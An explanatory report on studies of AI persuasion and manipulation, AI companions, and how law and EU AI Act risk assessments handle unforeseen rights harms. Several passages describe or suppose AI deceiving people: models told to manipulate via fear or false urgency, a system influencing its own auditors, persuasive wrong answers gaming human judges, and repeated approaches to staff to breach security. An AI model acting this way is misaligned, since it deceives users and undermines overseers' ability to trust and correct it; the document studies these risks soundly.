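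Chen and colleagues point out that a study with a fixed list of strategies cannot discover one that the model being studied came up with itself. They used a language model to help search the conversations for strategies without a list. This should catch more, but it would still miss any strategy that neither the researchers nor the language model could recognise.

A system can also find persuasive replies without anyone naming the technique behind them. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model, a reward model, to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger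 version of GPT-4o.

The researchers did not have to specify what the reward model should favor. In this case, its selections led the chatbot to make slightly more factual claims, which is a familiar form of influence. But the same procedure, with a more capable model and far more conversations, could produce a form of influence that no psychologist has described.

Researchers cannot yet predict which kind of training will make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant benefit from training models to copy successful conversations. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found a benefit from training on persuasive arguments, but no further gain from showing the model which of two arguments had worked better. Their 835 participants read texts rather than holding conversations, which may explain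 some of the difference. In that setting, GPT-4's texts changed minds no more than neutral texts did.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments were preregistered, which means the researchers committed to their methods before collecting the data.

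In the first three experiments, each participant rated a UK policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated the policy again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI system about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They held a four-round tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies and had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in the group could win £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising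 firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average, and no individual human reliably did better. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

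In the fourth experiment, participants were paid a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much smaller decision than changing a vote or a pension.

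The rules may have made the humans less persuasive by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply. All of them were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and the experiments did not test negotiators, politicians or experienced salespeople.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a conventional campaign video, 30 to 60 seconds long, in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges. On a scale from 0 (no support) to 1 (support), chatbots raised the average by 0.203 and the video by 0.135, or about 20 and 13.5 extra supporters in every 100 people. The chatbots made longer arguments, typically writing 614 words, while a minute of speech contains about 150. The result is useful to a campaign choosing between a chatbot and an advert, but it is weaker evidence of which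 is the more skilful persuader.

### Why AI did better

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI won mainly by delivering more information. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second.

The researchers first tried to make the humans more persuasive. For two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the system would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, the best human result, but the increase was not statistically significant. AI's lead over humans, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

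The researchers also limited the AI to about the same message length and speed as the debaters. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

Slowing the AI cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

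Because the researchers changed speed and length directly, there is good evidence that both matter. The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker, because longer messages contained more claims but also more of everything else. Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that convinces a particular reader, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

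An earlier experiment, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), suggested a different explanation. People answered quiz questions while a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet pushed them towards one of two answers. Claude was more persuasive, and the researchers thought this might be because it expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues checked their own conversations and found that conviction did not explain AI's lead. Different models may persuade in different ways, so a safety team that learned to spot one method could miss another.

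In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether people thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

### How often models manipulate, and whether it works

Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a model used manipulative methods and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour, because a change of opinion does not show whether the influence was honest. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements.

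The model had a hidden goal, such as getting someone to oppose a policy. In one version the researchers told it to use manipulation, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to an AI system. Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight methods, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

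The model used at least one of these methods in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the version told to manipulate was not significantly more effective than the other.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model used these appeals, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

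AI had the largest effect on investment decisions and the smallest on supplements, where in one comparison it did worse than the cards. People in India responded differently from people in the UK and the US on almost every measure. A developer who tested a model only on political questions in the UK could easily misjudge its effect on health decisions in India.

Both measurements have weaknesses when the form of influence is unforeseen. A search for eight known methods of manipulation would miss a ninth. Measuring changes in belief could show that a model had influenced someone, but not whether it did so through manipulation or a good argument. It would also detect only changes in beliefs that researchers had thought to ask about. If a conversation about farm subsidies also made someone more willing to share passwords, researchers who asked only about subsidies would not find out.

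### From a short chat to a superintelligence

These experiments make it hard to argue that machines will never match humans at persuasion, but they do not show that a superintelligence could persuade anyone of anything. More than half of the opponents who talked to AI did not support the policy afterwards. In the quiz, people chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude pushed them towards it and 35% of the time when a human did, and some would have chosen it anyway.

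The proposed mechanism also suggests a limit. When AI had to write at human length and speed, it was no better than the coached debaters, so its advantage may come from quantity rather than a superhuman choice of words. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about four points. If every tripling adds the same amount, another four points would take about 114 claims, or one every seven seconds of a 14-minute conversation. Few people could read that fast, let alone reply. A superintelligence would need to make each word more persuasive, and the experiments do not show how far that is possible.

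Making models larger has made them only modestly more persuasive. In the 2025 study, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add about 4.8 if the trend continued. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. This suggests that knowing a few facts about someone's age and politics would do little to help a chatbot persuade them, but it is weaker evidence about a system that had read their private messages for ten years.

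The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Persuasion that fades can still do harm if the person acts immediately, for example by revealing a password.

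Outside an experiment, most people would not spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger. These participants were paid about £12 an hour. To influence a large public, reaching more people can matter more than being more persuasive. A message that convinces 10% of 1,000 readers changes 100 minds, while one that convinces 1% of a million changes 10,000.

AI also has the advantage of scale. Enough copies of a chatbot could hold 10,000 conversations at once, as many as a typical canvasser in the experiment had held in a career. A system trying to get past a security check needs only one person to give in. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of giving in, a system that approached 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of success.

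None of the experiments tested influence on a whole community. A person who changes their mind alone may change it back after talking to friends. If the same system has also spoken to the friends, they may confirm the new belief, or they may compare notes and discover that it told each of them something different. The influence of rival systems might cancel out. Even then, the companies that build them would have power over public debate because they could choose which positions their models argue for.

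Short experiments also don't show how trust develops. In the quiz, the researchers told Claude to mislead people on about half of the questions, and its influence weakened over repeated questions, probably because people noticed that it was often wrong. A system with a long-term aim could give good advice 99 times and lie only about the decision that mattered.

### AI companions

Millions of people may already be building that kind of trust. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup warns that the survey can't show whether AI made them lonely, loneliness led them to AI, or something else explains both. About 93% had at least one strong in-person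 friendship.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains that an AI companion that seems reliable and never judges encourages people to reveal more about themselves, which deepens the relationship and their reliance on it. A person in such a relationship may give a chatbot far more personal information than the few facts researchers used to tailor political arguments.

Following people over time gives better evidence than a single survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for an average of 12 months. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

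*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which researchers adjusted a chatbot's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with users. It reports that relationship-seeking chatbots made people more attached, even as the quality of the relationship declined. Attachment was highest when the chatbot sought a relationship moderately, so a tester who checked only the most affectionate version would have missed the strongest effect. Distress at the thought of separation grew over the month in every group, but faster among people using relationship-seeking chatbots.

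AI can also affect people's social lives when nobody is trying to form a relationship or change a belief. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used AI mainly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for 14 days and others for one day. The 14-day group became less lonely and spent more time with others. They were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after resuming AI use.

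The change in loneliness was small, and the participants knew they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers. But their explanation, that they asked other people for help when they didn't use AI, is plausible. A chatbot that fixed a spreadsheet would have passed a test for manipulation, even if the user would otherwise have asked a colleague and stayed to talk.

### When evaluators can be influenced

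People who evaluate a persuasive AI system often have to read what it writes, which exposes them to its persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful aims could influence its auditors.

The participants in these studies were not auditors, but their mistakes would be serious in an auditor. They could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, and false claims left them feeling as well informed as true ones did. Participants in the donation experiment also rated AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers. An expert auditor would presumably do better, at least on familiar subjects.

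Training can make this worse without anyone intending it. If developers reward answers that human judges approve of, a wrong answer that convinces the judges earns the same reward as a right one. The developers may then see approval rise and conclude that the system has become more accurate.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges has a 20% chance of being fooled, independently of the others, a majority will be fooled about 10% of the time. If any argument that fools one judge also fools the other two, the figure stays at 20%, even though a decision signed by three judges looks more convincing than a decision signed by one.

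Experiments avoid part of the problem by comparing people who talked to the system with people who did not, so nobody has to say whether they were influenced. Developers could similarly have some evaluators judge a record of the system's actions without reading its explanations. They could also make the system write short messages, since limiting length and speed removed AI's lead over the debaters. But short messages also leave out information that an honest system would have given, and a record of actions may make little sense without an explanation. If no human fully understands a plan, evaluators might have to rely on the system's own account of why it is safe.

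## Breaches of basic rights that nobody has listed

Manipulation can cost people money or damage their health. It can also breach a fundamental right, which is a basic entitlement that a constitution, charter or treaty protects. Courts can usually recognise a breach if the victim can say what happened, which right it affected and who was responsible. A superintelligence, or people using one, might harm someone who could not say any of these things.

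### How a court recognises a breach

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries. Its Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, but lets public authorities interfere for good reasons. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, set out the test for whether an interference is justified. With the steps that come before it, the test gives judges five questions:

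1. Does the complaint concern something that the right protects?
2. Did someone interfere with it, and is the state responsible?
3. Did the interference have a basis in law that people could find and understand?
4. Did it have a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?
5. Was it "necessary in a democratic society", which includes being proportionate to the aim?

Suppose a city council collects half-hourly electricity readings from every home to find people who illegally let rooms to tourists. The readings show when residents get up, go out and go to bed, so collecting them interferes with private life. If no law allows this, the council would lose in court. If a law allows it and the aim is legitimate, judges still have to decide whether the council needed readings from every home. It probably did not if it could have checked the addresses on rental websites instead.

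*Article 8 European Convention on Human Rights*, a page on the student law site e-lawresources, explains that the person complaining must first show an interference with their rights, which the state must then justify. This is hard for people who do not know what happened to them. The *Big Brother Watch* case began after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013 that British and American agencies were collecting communications in bulk. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that the British system had breached Article 8, partly because no independent body authorised the interception. Since 1978 the court has let people challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that anyone spied on them, but they still need some reason to suspect that the surveillance exists.

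### New ways to violate old rights

People can have a well-established right and still fail to foresee a new way of violating it. In 2013 the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers to predict private traits. Liking curly fries, for example, was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups.

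A list of sensitive information drawn up in 2005 would have included medical records and private letters, but not casual online comments. Language models can now infer personal traits from such comments at low cost. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 comments that people had posted on Reddit, and it guessed traits such as location, income and sex correctly about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a commuter's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" reveals the city, because this unusual driving manoeuvre is associated with Melbourne.

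Judges can often extend an old right to cover a new way of breaching it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some people's declarations of interests to be published online. These could include a partner's name, and the court decided that the name counted as sensitive data because a reader could infer someone's sexual orientation from it.

If an AI system infers an illness from 10,000 supermarket purchases, neither the shopper nor a judge may realise that the purchases reveal anything. Extending the law on sensitive information to cover such inferences would also create a problem. If information is sensitive whenever a sufficiently capable system could infer something private from it, nearly all information is sensitive, and a supermarket can no longer tell which records need special care.

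### Effects too small to notice

Suppose many large employers use the same AI system to choose whom to interview, and it picks 10% of men and 9.5% of equally qualified women. If 100,000 women apply, about 500 of them miss an interview because of the difference. None can tell that she is one of the 500, because 90% of the men also got no interview. An employer with 1,000 applicants of each sex would on average interview five fewer women than men, and chance alone often produces a bigger gap.

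A regulator who combined all the applications could find the gap, but only if they knew each applicant's sex. For traits such as ethnicity, privacy law restricts collecting the data needed for the comparison. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act extended the legal basis for using sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias. That helps with groups the law already protects, but not if the system disadvantages a group that no statistician would think to compare, such as people who fill in forms late at night.

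Some effects may be too small to breach any individual's rights but still change the result of an election. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of subtle manipulation in political messages. If candidate A would have won by 505,000 votes to 495,000, and a campaign persuades one in 100 of A's supporters to switch, B wins by 100 votes. Each of the 5,050 people who switched may have received a message no worse than an ordinary advert, so a judge who examined the messages one at a time might find nothing wrong. A single conversation with a chatbot can already change the minds of more than one person in 100, at least for a while.

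### Harms that no right covers yet

Sometimes the victim knows what happened and who did it, but has no right to invoke. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published *The Right to Privacy* in the Harvard Law Review. They complained that "instantaneous photographs" and newspapers had invaded private and domestic life. The first Kodak camera, which amateurs could carry anywhere, had gone on sale two years earlier.

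Warren and Brandeis explained why people had not previously needed a legal right to privacy. When photography was slow, people usually had to sit for a portrait, so they had an agreement with the photographer and could sue if the portrait was misused. Once a stranger could take a picture secretly, there was no agreement to enforce. The old law had protected people's faces only because cameras were slow, and nobody had needed to notice this until cameras got faster.

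American courts took time to accept the argument. A flour company printed a picture of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on about 25,000 advertisements without asking her. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled four to three that she had no right to privacy. The state passed a law against such advertising the following year, and in 1905 Georgia's highest court became the first in any state to recognise the right, 17 years after the first Kodak camera. If technology advanced ten times as fast, that much technological change would take about 20 months, and there is little reason to expect judges and legislators to work ten times faster.

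The history is partly reassuring because people recognised the harm quickly, and Warren and Brandeis could base much of their argument for a right to privacy on older cases about unpublished letters and drawings. But their readers could all imagine being photographed without permission. A harm that depends on facts about the mind that only a superintelligence understands might have nobody to argue for protection against it.

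### Mental privacy and freedom of thought

Lawyers are now having a similar argument about technology that reads or influences the mind. In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new or reinterpreted rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty includes the freedom to refuse technology that alters the mind, and psychological continuity protects a person's sense of remaining the same person.

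Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information obtained from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes brain-sensing headsets, to delete data collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. California added neural data to its privacy law in 2024, but its definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Someone's mood therefore counts as neural data if a company reads it from a headset, but not if the company infers it from messages to a chatbot, though other parts of the privacy law may apply. The definition covers a device that legislators could foresee, but someone who confides in an AI companion every night may reveal more than any headset can measure.

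The alternative is to rely more on freedom of thought, which human rights treaties already protect. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that it include freedom from having to reveal one's thoughts, being punished for them and having them impermissibly altered. His version is broader than Chile's amendment because it doesn't depend on the technology used. It also covers manipulation, which a right to mental privacy would not cover if the manipulator learned nothing new about the victim.

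States may restrict privacy if they can justify it, but freedom of thought bars any interference with a person's inner thoughts, however good the aim. If every attempt to change someone's mind counted as interference, adverts and sermons would be unlawful. Judges would have to decide which kinds of influence count, and the treaties give them little guidance. Some critics think that a long list of new rights would weaken the existing ones. A broad existing right seems the better choice for unforeseen harms, provided that judges are willing to apply it to cases its drafters never imagined.

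### Harm without a wrongdoer

Suppose ten banks each reject 30% of loan applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If they all buy the same AI system and it gives them the same answer, the chance is 30%. Each bank is free to refuse the loan, and none decides that the applicant should never be able to borrow. Uuk and colleagues list this kind of dependence on a few models as a source of risk, under the name algorithmic monoculture.

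Determining who is at fault is difficult even when only one system is involved. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, points out that negligence law assumes a chain of human causes. When an autonomous system behaves unpredictably, the fault could lie in the programmer's code, the operator's supervision, the manufacturer's design or what the system learned on its own, and each person involved may have acted reasonably.

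Human rights law has a partial answer, because a state can breach a right by failing to act. The Council of Europe's *Right to respect for private and family life* cites the case of Christine Goodwin, a transgender woman in Britain. The state had not prevented her surgery, but it breached her right to private life by refusing to alter her official documents afterwards. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights went further and found that Switzerland had breached Article 8 by doing too little about climate change. The court did not need to identify the company whose emissions caused a particular heatwave, which no judge could have done.

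Victims of an AI system could similarly complain that their government had failed to regulate it. But when the court decides whether a state should have protected someone's life from another person, it asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk. A government that could not have foreseen the danger has a good defence.

### Could AI systems hold rights?

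One proposed solution to the missing wrongdoer is to make the AI system itself a legal person, as companies already are. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman thinks this would make things worse, because a manufacturer could direct victims' claims to a machine that owned nothing. He argues that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and none should at present.

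Others argue that it would be unjust to deny status to a machine that reasons and converses like a human. If they are right, there may be victims whom no court can recognise, much as Roman courts treated slaves as property. Chesterman replies that the comparison risks trivialising the achievement of human rights, since imitating a feeling is different from having one. He adds that with superintelligence, the question may eventually become whether AI recognises humans.

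### What "reasonably foreseeable" leaves out

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. *Article 3* of the Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. The effect on the market may come from the model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to fundamental rights, health, safety, security or society as a whole.

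The word "actual" covers harm that has happened, even if nobody expected it, and "reasonably foreseeable" covers future harm that a sensible person could expect. Neither covers future harm that nobody could reasonably foresee. Such harm becomes actual once it occurs, but by then it is too late to prevent irreversible damage. If the harm consists of many small effects that go unnoticed, nobody can show that it is actual.

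The mention of reach narrows the gap, because a model with hundreds of millions of users could affect the whole market through its popularity, whether or not anyone had foreseen a particular harm. A company could then know that its model posed a systemic risk without knowing which harms to look for.

The limit makes sense because a law that punished companies for failing to foresee the unforeseeable would not tell them what to do differently, and it might discourage harmless products as much as dangerous ones. How much the limit excludes depends on how precisely someone has to describe a harm for it to count as foreseeable. After Kosinski's study, any developer could foresee that AI would find new ways to infer private facts, but hardly anyone could foresee which harmless-looking fact would next reveal something private. If regulators accept the general description, a company must at least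 look for new kinds of inference, whereas if they require a specific one, the company can wait until somebody else finds it.

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects that some AI technologies present uncertainties for which nobody can calculate either. For example, a bank can estimate how often its software wrongly refuses a loan, but not the probability of a kind of harm it has never thought of. Entering "low" for that probability in a risk assessment would be worse than leaving it blank, since a later reader might mistake it for a finding.

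The Act's definition of a serious incident has a related gap. It includes death and serious damage to health, property, the environment or infrastructure, but it includes a breach of fundamental rights only if it breaks an EU law protecting them. A harm like Abigail Roberson's, which no law yet covered, would not qualify.

### Impact assessments under Article 27

The AI Act also requires some organisations to consider people's rights before they use a high-risk AI system. *Article 27*, also on the European Commission's website, applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services. The assessment has six parts:

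1. how the organisation will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect
4. which specific harms they risk
5. how humans will oversee the system
6. what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

Organisations do not have to comply with this duty until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The Commission published the draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

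Campaigners disagree about the 2026 amendments to the fundamental rights assessment, which let an organisation refer to any data protection assessment it has already written. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the exercise to data protection. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a non-profit that works on civil liberties, welcomes the result, because organisations must still assess fundamental rights and some companies had wanted to abolish the duty. Who is right will depend on how carefully regulators read the forms. For the hiring system described above, a data protection assessment might find that the system stored every application securely, without mentioning the 500 missing interviews.

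The Commission has also recommended a method for EU-funded researchers to rate risks to rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging. Averaging can hide a severe effect. If a system had a level-1 effect on nine rights and a level-4 effect on a tenth, the average would be only 1.3. But the method gives researchers nowhere to record a harm that no existing right covers.

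Article 27 helps most when an organisation knows its own setting well. A housing office can work out that elderly tenants may struggle with an online complaints form, which the software's developer might miss. The article helps less when the system has abilities the organisation doesn't know about. The Act requires an update when the organisation "considers" that something has changed, so the organisation has no duty to react to a change it hasn't noticed.

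### What the Code of Practice asks developers to look for

Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A developer that follows it must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them are systemic.

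Victims may not notice one of the four named risks, harmful manipulation, since its description includes influence that people "cannot reasonably detect". Discrimination and privacy are not among the four. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected to leaving them off the main list in an earlier draft, although the European Commission's *Recital 110*, which gives the Act's examples of systemic risk, mentions both. The final version tells companies to draw on them as examples when compiling their own lists. A company must therefore assess the risk of a cyberattack in every case, but it assesses discrimination in full only if it first decides that discrimination is a systemic risk.

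Several parts of the Code could help identify dangers that nobody has listed. Companies agree to study incidents and near misses, and to give outside evaluators access to their models after release. They can also interview ordinary people, including vulnerable groups, who may notice harms that experts overlook. Some tests must be open-ended and look for "unexpected behaviours". The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

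However, companies do open-ended testing after they have identified their risks, to understand each of them better. A tester looking for unexpected cyberattack methods may well find something else, and a new finding can make the company restart the process. But the Code does not clearly require companies to search without a particular risk in mind. A risk that nobody has identified cannot stop a release, because companies repeat the process until all identified risks are acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

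### A catalogue from 86 papers

A company that has to compile its own list could start with the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues. They screened 1,452 documents from three academic databases and kept 86, from which they drew 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare.

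Uuk and colleagues also listed 50 sources of risk, several of which explain how a breach can escape notice. Harm may be subtle or slow to appear, a system may be too complex for anyone to prove what caused the harm, and responsibility may be split between many organisations. They conclude that systemic risks usually build up gradually, like climate change, instead of arriving as single events. This suggests that a regulator who acts only after an incident report could be slow to respond.

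The taxonomy is less useful as a list of breaches. It describes the fundamental rights category only as the large-scale erosion or violation of rights and freedoms, which doesn't help a company decide what to test. The researchers did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible, and they described their reading as a rapid first review. They also chose their search terms from a handful of papers, so they could have missed papers that describe the same harms in different words.

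### Breaches that people foresaw

The opposing view is that focusing on unlisted breaches is a distraction, because many of the worst breaches were foreseeable and the people in charge ignored the warnings. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports this view.

The Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards childcare. If parents could not account for a small part of the cost, the office often demanded the whole allowance back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Between 2005 and 2019 it wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as fraudsters, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 people as victims. From 2013, software trained on past cases gave applications a risk score, and lacking Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored so high.

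The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had used nationality unlawfully and still held dual-nationality records on 1.4 million people in 2018. It fined the office €2.75 million, and later another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of about 270,000 people. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000.

Little about this breach was new. Discrimination by nationality was an old wrong, the parents noticed their debts, and the tax office was plainly responsible. One of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised in March 2017 that it had wronged about 300 parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman recommended compensation that August. Managers did not follow Palmen's advice, and the highest administrative court kept approving the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. Officials also had a reason not to look too closely,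 because politicians had demanded toughness after news of a benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang in 2013.

Australia's Robodebt scheme followed a similar course. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used averaged income figures to claim unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, although its lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not comply with the law.

Article 27 would have required the Dutch tax office to answer some of the right questions, such as which groups the software would affect and how they could complain. But the office disregarded its own lawyer, so it could also have answered these questions badly. In cases like these, people need an outside body with the power to stop the system more than they need a longer list of dangers.

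In the Dutch case, parents saw their own debts but not their risk scores, so no family could tell that nationality had played a part. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, spotted a pattern because many of her clients had used the same childminding agency. If those clients had been spread across the country, each with a different lawyer, the pattern would have been much harder to see.

Such scandals also do not show that most breaches are foreseeable, because inquiries study only the breaches that somebody noticed. Those are more likely to involve familiar rights, large losses and an obvious culprit. If a government department breached people's rights in a way that nobody recognised, there would be no inquiry and no count of the victims.

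## How risk assessments look for dangers nobody has listed

Assessors have to search deliberately for unlisted dangers, because people don't investigate harms they haven't recognised. They collect lists of risks, question experts, write scenarios, run fixed tests and ask people to attack the system. These methods work best on dangers that someone has already described. Even testers who are free to try anything will report only what looks like a failure to them.

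### Lists of known risks

An assessor can start with the AI Risk Repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched academic databases, followed up references and asked experts for suggestions (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The March 2026 version draws on 74 documents, each with its own way of classifying AI risks. The researchers copied out 1,725 risks and sorted most of them into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 narrower subdomains.

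The average document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. A company that relied on one of them would probably miss dangers that other people had already published. Combining the lists is an easy way to find these unknown knowns, and it also shows which subjects most people neglect. Only 7% of the documents covered risks from interactions between AI systems, and only 3% covered the welfare of AI systems.

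According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025. Its headings have hardly changed, since the repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) counted 23 subdomains in December 2024, one fewer than now. The stable headings make the list look nearly complete, but the growth in entries suggests it is far from complete. One heading, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", could cover almost any harmful ability a future system might have, but it gives testers nothing specific to test.

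The researchers left out documents that were not in English or that dealt with a single sector or a single type of risk, so a danger described only in a paper about hospital software would be missing. The database also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks might combine. A system that infers private facts and another that writes persuasive messages could together produce a fraud that neither could produce alone. The 24 subdomains form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, and nobody has gone through them all.

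### Expert panels

A panel of experts can supply the missing probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Its three rounds ran between September and November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

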